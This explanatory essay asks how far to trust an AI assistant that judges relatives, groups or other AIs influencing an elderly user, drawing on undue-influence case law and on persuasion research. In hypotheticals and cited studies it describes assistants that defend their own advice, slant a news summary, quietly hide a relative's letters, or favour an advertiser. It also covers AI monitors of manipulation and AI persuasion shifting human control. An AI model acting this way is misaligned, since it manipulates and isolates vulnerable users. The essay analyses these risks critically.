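# When an AI judges rival influences on the person it advises

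## What is the problem when an AI judges other influences on the person it advises?

An AI assistant is a program, today usually a large language model with a chat interface, that answers questions, drafts text and gives advice. People consult assistants about private matters as well as work, and over months of use an assistant may affect what its user believes, whom she trusts and what she decides to do. Relatives, friends, institutions and, increasingly, other AI systems affect those things too. The user may ask the assistant whether one of them has too much influence over her, or the assistant may raise the matter itself. An assistant that gives an opinion is judging its own competitors for influence over her. The problem is how far anyone should trust that judgment, and what would make it more trustworthy.

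Suppose Ruth is 78 and lives alone. For two years an assistant has helped her write letters, gone through her bills and bank statements, and summed up the news each morning. This spring three parties have each urged something the assistant advised against. Her nephew wants her to sell the house and move to a flat near his, where he could help with her paperwork. Her prayer group hopes she will give a tenth of her pension to its building fund. Her bank's AI adviser recommends that she move her savings from a deposit account into a fund the bank manages. One evening Ruth asks the assistant whether someone is manipulating her.

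Those facts don't settle the question. The nephew may worry about his aunt, or he may want the money from the house, or both. Believers often give to their congregations, and some congregations pressure lonely members. The bank's fund may be poor value, or it may suit her better than a deposit account that is losing value to inflation. The case is peculiar because Ruth has asked an assistant that has already argued the other side of all three questions. The assistant also has a good deal of influence over her, but she hasn't included it in her list of suspects.

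That influence can be considerable. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent twenty minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with the model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, against 59.5% of a control group that had chatted with the model about hobbies. These figures are self-reported, but the rate was no lower when the advice had larger consequences. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how repeated advice affects people's other relationships. After five daily conversations about relationship problems, its 992 participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen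 in two of the three groups. In the third, whose chatbot used a questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Every group used AI, so the chatbot may not be the whole cause of the decline. If it is part of the cause, an assistant can make someone less comfortable asking people who might correct its advice, even if it never criticizes them.

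### Terms

Ruth is the *principal*, the person the assistant serves and advises. The nephew, the prayer group and the bank's adviser are *rival influences*: people, groups or other AIs that also shape the principal's beliefs, values or choices. A rival need not be hostile, and the nephew may hardly know the assistant exists. A *stake* is anything that makes one verdict about a rival better than another for the assistant or its developer, whether or not the assistant is aware of it. Ruth is worried about *undue influence*, an old legal phrase for influence that replaces a person's own judgment instead of informing it.

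Undue influence can take more than one form. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, adopts a common distinction between coercion, persuasion and manipulation. Coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, as when the nephew says he will stop driving Ruth to the hospital unless she sells. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to deliberate. If the nephew goes through Ruth's heating bills with her and reminds her of last winter's fall, he is using *rational persuasion*, which changes someone's mind openly, by reasons and evidence that she can assess. Manipulation covertly subverts a person's decision-making, often by exploiting a weakness she is unaware of, as when the nephew rings Ruth late at night with stories of burglaries and keeps quiet about the friend who hopes to buy the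 house cheaply.

The same words can support a person or exploit her. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that nudges a person to stand up. If her vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge supports her; if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on customer behaviour, it may be exploitation. A judge therefore needs to know whose interests an influence serves and what the person understands about it, and a transcript may contain neither. Ruth is sensible to ask somebody else, because introspection is not much help to her either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out that the most effective manipulation leaves its target without a full grasp of how or why her judgment is shifting.

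### Influencer, judge and guard

The assistant plays three roles with Ruth. As an *influencer*, it shapes what she thinks through its advice and its choice of stories for the morning summary. As a *judge*, it decides whether someone else's influence on her is acceptable. As a *guard*, it acts on those judgments by warning her, drafting a refusal for her, or putting the nephew's letters at the bottom of the pile.

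Each of these roles is familiar and mostly harmless on its own. An old friend with strong opinions influences Ruth, and she knows the opinions are his. A social worker from outside the family can judge the nephew's conduct with nothing of her own to defend. A spam filter protects Ruth without advising her on where to live.

The problem arises when the same assistant advises Ruth, judges her other influences and guards her against them. Her nephew's plan contradicts the assistant's own advice, so the assistant has a reason to judge against it. A mistaken verdict also tends to persist, because once Ruth has stopped taking her nephew's calls, she no longer hears the things that might have shown it to be wrong. As rivals drop away, the assistant's share of the influence on her grows, whether or not anyone meant it to. Human carers can end up in the same position, and in some circumstances courts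 require a carer who has benefited from a gift to prove that the giver made it freely.

An AI that guards a person against manipulation also influences that person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a tool that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and alerts the user to manipulative tactics. In one version, brief warnings made participants less likely to comply with the chatbot, but they reported no greater awareness of manipulation. Their behavior had changed without their seeing why, which is close to what the tool was meant to prevent. The paper therefore calls such a monitor a second layer of persuasion and cautions that someone with bad incentives could use the same mechanism to steer people.

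It would also be a strong layer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI's lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human writing speed, so the lead seems to come from the quantity of information an AI can produce. The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, and nobody has given Ruth's assistant that instruction. But an assistant that guards her against a rival AI has the same capacity to persuade as the rival, and neither the nephew nor the prayer group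 can match it.

### Where a stake comes from

One source is training. Developers commonly tune assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, traces sycophancy, the tendency to affirm whatever the user already thinks, to this method, and observes that it arises whatever the developer's business model. Sycophancy could bias the answer to Ruth's question either way, because the assistant would tend to say that her nephew is manipulating her if she is cross with him and that he isn't if she dotes on him. Training that rewards continued use would bias the assistant more consistently against the nephew, since Ruth will open it less often if she lives near him and he is willing to do her paperwork.

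A reward for continued use often reflects the developer's commercial interest, which can also influence the AI in other ways. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) raises the possibility that a conversational AI might put an advertiser ahead of the user without her knowledge. If a competing bank paid the maker of Ruth's assistant, the maker would have a reason to want the assistant to find fault with her bank's adviser. Before the present generation of chatbots, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) complained in *AI loyalty* that assistants such as Siri and Alexa appeared to serve the user while conflicts of interest in their design quietly benefited the companies behind them.

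Lange argues that a conflict arises when the developer ties measures of engagement to retention or revenue. Feedback that tracks real benefit to users creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect stand-in for benefit, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence rather than a conflict. When there is a conflict, Lange argues, nobody can rely on the resulting judgment, even if the intentions behind it are good and a particular decision turns out to be correct. Lange compares this to a trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture from which she personally profits, and who is in breach even if the venture succeeds.

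This is a sound rule for deciding what arrangements a developer may set up. It is less useful to Ruth that evening, because a judge with a stake in the outcome can still be right. The nephew may really be after the house, and the assistant, which has seen two years of her bank statements, may be the only one able to notice. If she simply disregards what it says, she could lose a great deal.

An AI can have a stake in these judgments even without commercial pressure. Aguirre and colleagues expected that a loyal AI could be more faithful than a human doctor or lawyer, since it would presumably have no salary or pride to protect. That presumption looks weaker now that researchers have measured *self-preference* in language models, a tendency to rate themselves, their output or their developer above others of equal merit. A model may have learned this in training without anyone intending it.

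An assistant can also have a stake without a selfish motive. Suppose it advised Ruth to keep the house and still assumes that this was good advice. On that assumption, the nephew is repeatedly pressing her to make a mistake that he stands to gain from. His conduct then looks a lot like manipulation, and the assistant can reach that conclusion while caring only about Ruth's welfare.

Some evidence suggests that models defend their own advice in unhelpful ways. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports on a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged a model's analysis, the model argued harder instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion even where the analysis was incorrect. Business analysis is very different from family quarrels, and the behaviour may reflect a trained habit of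 argument more than anything like conviction.

It also seems at odds with sycophancy, since a sycophantic model would be expected to give way. The two tendencies do conflict when the principal disputes the advice. But when a third party disputes it, both can lead to the same answer, because an assistant that blames the nephew may please Ruth while upholding its own advice. This is an inference that neither Lange nor Stackpole tests.

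### How the verdict can go wrong

The most obvious error is to condemn a legitimate rival. A little arithmetic shows how a stake leads to it. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the nephew is manipulating Ruth. Let *F* be the harm from a *false alarm*, a warning about a legitimate influence, and *M* the harm from missing real manipulation. An impartial judge warns her when the expected harm from silence, *pM*, exceeds the expected harm from a warning, (1 − *p*)*F*, which happens when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25%.

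If the judge gains a benefit *b* from issuing a warning, whether or not the nephew is guilty, the threshold falls to (*F* − *b*)/(*F* + *M*). With *F* = 1, *M* = 3 and *b* = 0.4, it falls from 25% to 15%, so a nephew whose probability of guilt is 20% gets a warning that an impartial judge would withhold. The judge has not lied, and its estimate of *p* may be honest. Confidence in its own earlier advice causes a different distortion by raising its estimate of *p*. A developer who removed every commercial benefit would reduce *b* to zero but would not correct this second distortion.

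The opposite error is to clear a real predator in order to look neutral. A developer who fears headlines about AI breaking up families might train the assistant to give relatives the benefit of the doubt, which makes *b* negative. At −0.4 the threshold rises to 35%, so the assistant says nothing about a nephew at 30%. Answering "only you can judge that" also leaves Ruth without a warning, and if the nephew is a predator, it harms her as much as telling her he is trustworthy.

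An assistant can also err by overlooking its own influence. This calculation misses that error because the assistant never includes itself among the influences it judges. It might tell Ruth, accurately, that the bank earns a fee on the fund and that her nephew tends to ring when she is tired, but not that the assistant itself chose the stories about property fraud she has been reading all spring. A test that scored only its judgments of rivals could give it full marks despite this omission.

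### Beyond one household

The question also bears on who will shape the long-run future. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and AIs with goals of their own control 1%. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that gains them about as much, to use later as they see fit. If so, humans can expect to keep roughly their 99%, provided that aligned AIs act for them as ably as the other AIs act for themselves. Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. Two of them concern persuasion. If an AI pursues whatever its principal wants, an opponent can defeat it by changing what she wants. And if a simple ideology is easier to spread than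 a subtle set of values, people with subtle values cannot copy the strategy of those who spread the simple one. An AI that is to preserve its principal's share of influence must therefore protect her from persuasion as well as look after her money. One defence Christiano mentions is to talk to other people only in tightly controlled settings, but he doubts that humans would accept being so cut off. The AI that controlled the settings would also be a persuader itself, with freer access to her than anyone else, and if it took control of her values, the assumption would fail just as it does when a rival does so.

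## How does the law treat a caregiver who is both protector and suspect?

Courts were dealing with disputes like Ruth's long before AI assistants existed. A carer who lives with an old woman, pays her bills and answers her door is better placed than anyone to protect her from exploitation or to exploit her. A judge who hears the case later, often after the woman has died, seldom has direct evidence of what the carer told her in private. English and American courts respond mainly with rules about proof and procedure, which determine who has to explain a gift, whose advice counts, and what a protector must show before shutting other people out. Most of these rules came from property disputes.

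### From trust to presumption

Whoever alleges undue influence must normally prove it. The leading account of when that changes is the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which lawyers call *Etridge (No 2)*. It decided eight appeals, each about a wife who had mortgaged her share of the family home to secure her husband's debts or those of his business. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, described two forms of undue influence. One is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. In the other, someone takes unfair advantage of influence he has gained over another person through their relationship. He may not need to argue or threaten, because a person who has left her affairs in his hands tends to agree to whatever he proposes.

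The presumption of undue influence deals with this second form. Suppose Ruth moves to the flat, lets her nephew run her finances for two years, and gives him £200,000 from the sale of her house, then later regrets it and sues. She must first prove that she placed trust and confidence in him over her money, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. She must then show that the gift calls for explanation, which under *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) means that it is too large for friendship, family feeling, charity or other ordinary motives to account for. A gift of most of what she owns would easily meet that test, but a cheque at Christmas would not. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed undue influence behind every birthday present.

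Once Ruth has proved both facts, the court can infer that her nephew obtained the money by undue influence unless he offers a satisfactory explanation. Lawyers call this a shift in the evidential burden, because the nephew now has to produce evidence and will probably lose if he has none. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father had persuaded his children to mortgage their future share of family property to cover his debts. The children won, although the judge had no direct evidence of pressure that he could rely on. They were still under their father's control and knew little of business, and their father did not come to court to explain himself.

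The presumption is a method of inference, and the judge still weighs all the evidence at the end of the trial. Its strength also varies, so the more a transaction disadvantages the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be.

In a few relationships, courts presume that one person has influence over the other and will hear no evidence to the contrary. They presume it of a parent over a child, a guardian over a ward, a trustee over a beneficiary, a solicitor over a client and a doctor over a patient. They do not presume that the person abused that influence, so the gift must still call for explanation. Lord Nicholls did not include carers in his examples, but he refused to treat any list as complete because the test is whether one person actually relied on the other.

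*Hart v Burbidge* (2013) shows that the presumption of undue influence can decide a case even without evidence of coercion. According to Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors (2013)*, a mother transferred money to her daughter and son-in-law to buy a property, which they registered in their own names. The daughter also held a power of attorney over her mother's affairs. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her mother or turned her against her brothers, but still applied *Etridge*. The daughter could not rebut the presumption, and the brothers' side won.

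### What independent advice can do

The nephew's best answer would be that Ruth took advice from someone with no interest in the gift. In *Re Coomber* (1911), which Lord Nicholls quoted with approval, Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton said that such an adviser clearly explains the nature and consequences of the gift to the giver. The adviser need not approve of it, because a competent adult may make an unwise gift. But she can understand a gift and still be acting under someone's influence, so a solicitor's advice does not automatically rebut the presumption. The House of Lords treated whether the advice had an "emancipating effect" as a question of fact.

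*Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993) gave banks a reason to insist on such advice. A husband who wanted a loan persuaded his wife to offer her share of their home as security. Estates Gazette's *Barclays Bank plc v OBrien and another* recounts that he told her the charge was limited to £60,000 and would last only a few weeks. It was for a much larger sum. The House of Lords found in her favour, although the bank had not lied to her. According to Tan (1993), in *Creditor's rights against partners are restated*, a lender cannot enforce the security if the husband obtained his wife's agreement by undue influence or misrepresentation and the lender failed to take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that she agreed freely and knew the true facts.

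*Etridge* turned those reasonable steps into a procedure. A bank is "on inquiry", meaning it must take precautions, whenever one partner offers to guarantee the other's debts. Lord Nicholls extended the principle to any guarantor whose relationship with the debtor is not commercial. When a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank must write to her directly and ask her to choose a solicitor. It must tell her that the solicitor's confirmation is meant to prevent her from disputing the documents later. The bank sends the solicitor the relevant figures. The solicitor then meets her face to face, without her husband, and explains in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt and that the decision is hers alone. If the bank suspects that the husband has misled her, it must tell her solicitor why. In June 2025, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, the Supreme Court extended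 these precautions to a couple's joint loan if more than a trivial part of it goes to pay one partner's debts.

The precautions in this procedure make manipulation less likely without requiring anyone to find out whether the husband is manipulating his wife. The Court of Appeal had wanted the solicitor to satisfy himself that she was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if he was not satisfied and she insisted on going ahead. The House of Lords rejected that because solicitors are badly equipped for such an investigation, many wives would resent the questions, and every couple would bear the cost of protecting a presumably small minority. A solicitor should refuse to act only where it is glaringly obvious that the husband is grievously wronging his wife. In terms of the threshold calculation for Ruth's assistant, the judges gave great weight to *F*, the harm from a false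 alarm, and accepted that they would miss some real cases.

The judges also allowed the husband's own solicitor to advise the wife. They recognised that the solicitor might, perhaps unconsciously, rank her interests below her husband's, but they weighed this against the cost of a second solicitor and the advantage of one who already knew the family. The wives' lawyers had argued that independent advice, as solicitors then gave it, was a charade. Lord Nicholls responded by spelling out what the advice must contain, and he relied on the solicitor to withdraw if other loyalties threatened to inhibit him. That reliance is the weakest part of the scheme, because Lord Nicholls himself accepted that the solicitor might be unaware of his bias.

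### Why wills are different

If Ruth leaves her nephew the same money in her will, the presumption of undue influence does not apply. The judge in *Re Edwards* (2007) stated this rule in his summary of the law, which *Edwards v Edwards and others* reproduces. Undue influence over a will is a question of fact, and the person who alleges it must prove it.

Undue influence has a narrower meaning for wills than for lifetime gifts. Abuse of trust is enough to set aside a gift, but someone challenging a will must prove coercion, meaning pressure that overpowers the wishes of the testator (the person making the will) without persuading her. Relatives may appeal to her affection, gratitude or pity. As one Victorian judge put it, a testator "may be led but not driven". Coercion need not be violent. Another Victorian judge observed that a person close to death may be so weak that she will agree to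 anything for the sake of quiet.

The older judges saw nothing wrong in a child, spouse or lawyer pressing a claim to a legacy, provided the testator remained a free agent. This tolerance also has a practical justification, because a large gift leaves the giver poorer at once, whereas a will costs the testator nothing while she lives and she can revoke it. But the power to revoke gives her little protection if her carer decides whether she sees a solicitor.

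In *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a carer who was both protector and suspect. Anna Rea had a serious heart attack in 2009, and her daughter Rita moved in and became her principal carer. Anna was hard of hearing and used a wheelchair from about 2014. In 2015, at about 84, she made a will that left Rita the house and declared that her three sons did not help with her care. Rita had made the appointment with the solicitor and, at Anna's insistence, sat in on the first meeting. Anna's remarks about her sons worried the solicitor, who asked Anna's doctor to assess her. The doctor asked Anna whether she was under any pressure, and she said no. She signed the will at a second meeting, without Rita in the room. Her sons learned of the will only after she died.

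The Court of Appeal reversed a judge's finding that Rita had exerted undue influence. Lord Justice Newey reasoned that undue influence over a will is often improbable from the outset, since people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection and gratitude than on coercion. The appeal judges found no direct evidence that Rita had coerced her mother, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Will struck out for undue influence is restored on appeal at EWCA*, and gave weight to the professionals' testimony that Anna had been consistent. If Anna had given Rita the house during her lifetime, Rita would probably have had to justify the gift, though she might have managed with the solicitor's notes and the doctor's evidence. A carer with no such witnesses would struggle to keep a house received as a lifetime gift, but could keep one left to them in a will unless somebody proved coercion.

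The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, thinks the current law leaves old people too exposed. In *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), it argues that undue influence usually happens behind closed doors, that the testator, who is the chief witness, is dead by the time of the trial, and that a court with only circumstantial evidence is likely to conclude that the testator was legitimately persuaded. Clause 15 of its draft Bill (printed in full in Hearsay's *Significant Changes have been Recommended to Modernise Wills Law*) would let a court find undue influence if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it, unless someone proves the contrary on the balance of probabilities. The judge would have to consider the suspect's conduct in relation to the will, any relationship of influence, and the circumstances in which the testator made the will.

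Hearsay describes this as a statutory presumption, but the clause is milder, because a court "may" make the finding but need not. The clause also keeps the old definition of coercion, so a carer left a legacy out of gratitude would still be safe. But the person who knows most about how the testator came to make the will would now have to explain it.

The proposal is not yet law. The government owed the Commission a full response by May 2026 and missed the deadline (Macfarlanes, *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays*, 2026). On 29 October the chair of a House of Lords committee wrote to ask why. The minister replied that her department was working to publish its response "as soon as possible" (Rose, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, 25 November 2026). In the quoted remarks, she favours electronic wills and mentions safeguards for vulnerable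 people, but does not commit the government to clause 15. Macfarlanes note that ministers could adopt only some of the 31 recommendations.

### California's rule for paid carers

California already applies a presumption of fraud or undue influence to wills and trusts as well as gifts, but only against certain people, including paid carers of dependent adults. Dependent adults include people over 65 who cannot properly look after themselves or who have difficulty resisting fraud because of mental decline. Under section 21380 of the state's Probate Code, the presumption applies if a dependent adult signs a document benefiting her carer while the carer is working for her, or within 90 days before or after. The carer must rebut it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the English balance of probabilities. If she fails, she pays the costs of the case, including lawyers' fees.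 Section 21362 counts companionship and help with finances as care. The statute applies to persons, but an AI assistant that goes through Ruth's bank statements is doing one of the jobs it covers.

Under Section 21384, a giver can avoid the presumption before any dispute begins by having an independent lawyer review the document. The lawyer must have no legal, business, financial, professional or personal relationship with the beneficiary. The lawyer must counsel the giver, without any heir or proposed beneficiary present, on how the gift would affect her heirs and anyone who stood to benefit under an earlier will. The lawyer must also try to determine whether the gift results from fraud or undue influence, and then sign a certificate concluding that it does not.

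California therefore requires a lawyer with no ties to the other side and an opinion on whether anyone has exerted undue influence. The House of Lords thought both requirements too burdensome. The difference can be defended because the English procedure applies to a very common kind of loan that is usually innocent, while the California certificate applies to a much smaller class of gifts where the risk is higher.

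Even a narrow presumption can catch the wrong people. In *Bernard v. Foley* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the statute to two friends who had looked after a 97-year-old woman in the last weeks of her life. Her gift to them failed because the statute had no exception for friends. The legislature later exempted unpaid carers who had a personal relationship with the person before the care began. Section 21382 exempts gifts to close relatives, including nephews, and leaves them to the general law. The presumption might therefore apply to Ruth's cleaner but would not apply to her nephew, who could also exploit her.

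### Poisoning a mind against a relative

A helper can change a will without asking for anything, by telling the testator that her relatives are thieves. English lawyers call this *fraudulent calumny*. The name is recent, but *Fraudulent Calumny* (Lewison, 2024) traces the idea to two nineteenth-century cases. In *Allen v M'Pherson* (1847), a man complained that the testator's son and daughter had made up a report about his character and read it to their elderly father, who then cut the man's legacy. In *Boyse v Rossborough* (1857), relatives accused a wife of estranging her husband from his family.

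The modern statement of the law comes from *Re Edwards*. A mother's will left the bulk of her estate to her three sons equally. One of them then used untruthful accusations against the other beneficiaries to persuade her to make a new will that left everything to him. Maitland Chambers' *In the matter of the estate of Winifred Victoria Edwards (2007)* reports that the judge found undue influence. His summary of the law also recognised calumny as a separate ground for setting a will aside, where A "poisons the testator's mind" against B, who would otherwise be a natural beneficiary, by casting dishonest aspersions on B's character.

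A later judge broke the doctrine into elements, which Lewison lists. The accused must have made a false representation to the testator about a potential beneficiary's character, intending to change her will and either knowing the representation was false or being reckless about its truth. She must have made the will only because of it. The High Court had to interpret "only" in *Christodoulides v Marcou* (2017), where a daughter had slandered her sister to their mother and inherited everything. The judge held that the mother could have had other reasons as well, provided the slander was a cause.

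Lewison would loosen the test further. He argues that calumny is just one kind of fraud, so it should be enough that the speaker wanted the testator to act on the lie in some way, whether or not he had her will in mind. The lie need not be an insult either, since falsely telling her that an heir is already rich could also lead her to leave him nothing.

In *Whittle v Whittle* (2022), which Nelsons' *Helpful Decision On Fraudulent Calumny* describes, a dying man asked his son whether he had been burgling houses and whether the son's wife was a prostitute. The daughter who had spread such stories lost the right to defend the claim, so the court decided it on written evidence alone. When the accused contests the case, dishonesty is hard to prove. Cox and Gordon, in *Poisoning of the mind*, draw that lesson from *Ginger v Mickleburgh* (2026), in which their firm acted for four sisters who challenged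 their father's will.

The requirement of dishonesty also creates a gap. The judge in *Re Edwards* held that if a person believes what he tells the testator, the will cannot be set aside on that ground, even if what he says is untrue. English law has treated fraud in general this way since *Derry v Peek* (1889). A false statement is not fraudulent if the speaker honestly believes it, however unreasonable the belief, though the more unreasonable it is, the more a court may doubt that it was honestly held.

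A neighbour who shops for Ruth might see large transfers from Ruth's account to the nephew and conclude that he is robbing her, when he is actually using the money to pay for Ruth's new boiler. If the neighbour warns Ruth every week in good faith, and Ruth eventually cuts the nephew out of her will and leaves the money to the neighbour, the will stands. This is not calumny, because the neighbour believed the story, or coercion, because she convinced Ruth. The nephew still loses as much as he would have if the neighbour had lied.

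This leniency makes sense because if an honest mistake could undo a will, carers who noticed real theft would hesitate to mention it, and disappointed heirs would sue over unkind remarks. But the rule only separates honest people from dishonest ones, and having a stake in the outcome can lead an honest person to a false belief. The neighbour may have been quick to suspect the nephew because he had asked her to visit less often.

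An assistant that relies on its own earlier advice is prone to this sincere kind of error, and a test of dishonesty would clear it. The test is also hard to apply to a language model. If the model has something like beliefs, training may have made it too suspicious without making it insincere. If it has none, a court would have to look for dishonesty in the developer, whose staff know nothing about the nephew. A court might find a developer reckless if it knew its model made baseless accusations and did nothing, but that would cover only the worst cases.

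Selective truth is a related difficulty. The assistant that filled Ruth's morning summary with stories of property fraud told her nothing false, and Lewison notes that mere silence is not usually fraud in English law. It can be if the silent party caused the mistake or has a duty to disclose, as a fiduciary does. If courts treated an assistant's developer as a fiduciary, the assistant's omissions might matter as much as its statements.

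The presumption for lifetime gifts works better when the helper is sincere, because it starts from the helper's position and the size of the gift. In *Allcard v Skinner*, a woman who had joined an Anglican sisterhood gave almost all her property to its superior. The order's rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The judges did not think the superior had acted dishonestly, but they held that the woman had been entitled to challenge the gifts. She lost only because she waited about six years after leaving to bring her claim. Lord Justice Cotton explained that in such cases the court intervenes on grounds of public policy and need not find that the recipient did anything wrong.

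Lawyers still disagree about whether undue influence requires someone to have done wrong. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in 1995 that the doctrine is about the giver's impaired judgment, so an innocent recipient can be liable. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means somebody has misused their influence. On the first view, an assistant's good intentions would not excuse it. On the second, Ruth would have to identify some misuse, such as a failure to be candid with her.

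### When a protector may keep others away

A false accusation lasts longer if the accused cannot answer it. In *Boyse*, Lord Cranworth thought it might be equivalent to fraud for a wife to prejudice her husband against his relatives with falsehoods and then keep them from him so that he would never learn the truth. Modern judges also treat isolation as evidence. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a daughter, Ceri Jones, who distanced her mother from family, friends, social workers and the police. Her mother had signed a will with no lawyer or doctor involved. The judge held that Jones had overcome her mother's volition, and the will failed. The Law Commission identified isolated people as most at risk of financial abuse, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Coercive control*.

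A protector sometimes does need to keep someone away. The clearest rules apply to guardians, whom courts appoint to make personal decisions for adults unable to make their own. The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (2017) is a model law for American states, and Maine and Washington have enacted versions of it. Section 315 forbids a guardian to restrict the adult's visitors, calls, letters, electronic messages or social activities unless a court has specifically authorised it or a protective order already limits contact with the person concerned. The only other exception lets the guardian act without a court order if there is good cause to believe that contact with a specified person poses a risk of significant physical, psychological or financial harm. That restriction can last no more than seven business days if the person is a relative or already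 had a social relationship with the adult, and no more than 60 days otherwise. The guardian must go to court to extend it.

The shorter limit for relatives is defensible even though they commit a good deal of the abuse. Cutting an old tie does more harm if the guardian is wrong, and old friends and family are also the people most likely to notice if the guardian is misbehaving. A guardian who suspected Ruth's nephew could keep him away for about a week before having to persuade a judge.

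Ruth has no guardian, and she is free to see anyone she likes. An assistant that moved her nephew's letters to the bottom of the pile for a month, on its own suspicion and without telling her, would be restricting her contact in a way that section 315 does not allow even a guardian to do. A warning would leave her free to ring him, while hiding his letters takes away some of that freedom in a way she may never find out about.

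The hardest cases are about beliefs. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church thought the church had psychologically manipulated their children. They asked a San Francisco court to make them temporary conservators, the California term for guardians of adults, so that they could have their children "deprogrammed", meaning kept from the church and argued out of its teachings. A statute of the time allowed a conservatorship over someone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". After hearing expert testimony about coercive persuasion, the judge granted the orders.

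The California Court of Appeal overturned them. It thought the statutory phrase might have some meaning for property, where a loss is measurable, but was too vague to apply to ideas. A court could not decide whether a conversion came from faith or from coercive persuasion without questioning the validity of the faith, and religious freedom prevented that. The state could deprive adult believers of their liberty for treatment only if they were gravely disabled, which in California law meant roughly that a mental disorder left them unable to feed, clothe or house themselves.

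The parents may have been sincere, and some may have been right about how the church had recruited their children. But they wanted to correct the church's alleged control by taking control themselves. They sought to isolate their children and then argue one side to them at length, which resembled what they accused the church of doing. They also had a personal stake, because success would bring their children back.

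The law professor Richard Delgado argued for the opposite approach in *Religious Totalism* (1977). He wrote that recruiters tell converts the truth about a group only after the converts have lost much of their ability to judge it, so converts never give informed consent and some intervention can be justified. Under *Katz*, a convert's family has little recourse until the convert can no longer manage daily life. The California Supreme Court later allowed a narrower remedy in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), letting former members sue the church for fraud over claims that recruiters had concealed who they were. Because the suit concerned a specific deception, the court did not have to rule on whether anyone's faith was genuine. The former members had already left, so nobody had to be taken from the group against their will.

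### What carries over to an AI assistant

Some of this reasoning fits Ruth's assistant well. A court can ask a carer for an explanation without first finding that she did wrong, if she held a position of trust and something happened that ordinary motives do not explain. The carer's good character is also no reason to skip the private meeting with an independent adviser. Developers could adapt both ideas, along with the guardian's time limits, as design rules for assistants.

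The trigger is harder to adapt because the presumption applies to a transaction, and the assistant does not inherit property. It or its developer gains when Ruth relies more on it and less on other people, and that shift can happen over months without any single event that calls for explanation. The nearest equivalent to a suspicious gift might be something like Ruth cutting off a relative soon after the assistant has criticised him.

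Courts shift the burden partly because undue influence happens in private and the suspect is the best surviving witness. The evidence about an AI assistant could be better, because its conversations can leave a complete record and its developer can rerun the same model on the same facts with the nephew's name changed. But the developer usually controls the model and often the records, while the nephew controls neither, so there is still a case for making the developer explain what the assistant did.

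The largest difference is who decides. Judges are outsiders to a family quarrel and hear both sides after the events are over. The Reas' litigation began in 2017 and took almost seven years. The Court of Appeal ordered a complete retrial because the first judge had restricted the cross-examination of Rita on certain issues. Ruth's assistant reaches its opinion in seconds, while the events are still going on. It can therefore warn her before the money has gone, which no probate court can do. But its information about the nephew comes mainly from Ruth, who is upset with him, and he cannot question it about its advice to her on the house.

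## Can an AI tell undue influence from ordinary persuasion?

Because of the presumption of undue influence, a court often doesn't have to decide exactly where persuasion ends. Ruth's assistant has no such rule. To answer her the same evening, it has to consider what her nephew has been telling her and judge whether he is informing her or bypassing her judgment.

Paul Christiano has argued that AIs could in principle protect people from persuasion, as his strategy-stealing assumption requires. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, doubts that anyone knows how to build an AI that could do this for questions of value. They debated this in 2021 in the comments under *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano's fictional account of automated systems running an economy that humans no longer understood. Dai asked why AI-written propaganda had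 not driven the people in the story collectively insane. Christiano answered that their own AIs would keep most of it away from them.

### Christiano's argument from equal skill

In Christiano's picture, a person's software usually reads her messages before she does and tells her what effect the sender seems to intend, so that she can decide whether to open them and how to take them. The monitor in *AI Watchdog* is a simple version of this. Anyone who wants her attention may also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harming her, so an attacker risks a penalty even if the software catches only some attempts or catches them late.

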